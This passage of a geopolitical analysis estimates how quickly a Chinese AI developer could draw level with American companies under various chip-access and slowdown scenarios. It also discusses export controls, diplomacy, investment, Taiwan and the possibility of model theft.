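| Equal pace | 14 | 14 | Never |
| Restored access to chips | 14 | 18 | 39 months |
| American slowdown | 7 | 14 | 22 months |
| American slowdown and restored access | 7 | 18 | 14 months |

A slowdown to 7 points a year would be drastic, at half the old American pace and a quarter of the recent one. Restored access would shorten the time a Chinese developer needs to draw level from 22 months to 14, and would help it stay ahead afterwards. Without restored access, American companies could end their slowdown, use their larger stock of chips and probably retake the lead within one or two rounds of releases.

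Diplomacy could bring about both changes at once. China asked for relief from the memory controls in trade talks in 2025, and it might demand chips in return for agreeing to limits on AI. Neither country would gain if both kept to the limits, but if China evaded them while the United States complied, China would have more chips and a slower rival. This is one reason Amodei wants to keep the controls in place during negotiations.

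If the most powerful AI is still many years away, American investors may lose patience and cut spending on data centres, while the Chinese government keeps paying for chip factories. China could then catch up in computing power during the 2030s without any breakthrough. A conflict over Taiwan at that stage would hurt the United States much more than one in 2027.

China's fastest route to the lead would be to steal a superhuman AI researcher from an American company and use it to automate its own research. This would bring China level with the United States. To get ahead and stay there, China would also need a large new supply of chips, or the American company would have to stop using its own copy, for example because it judged the model unsafe.
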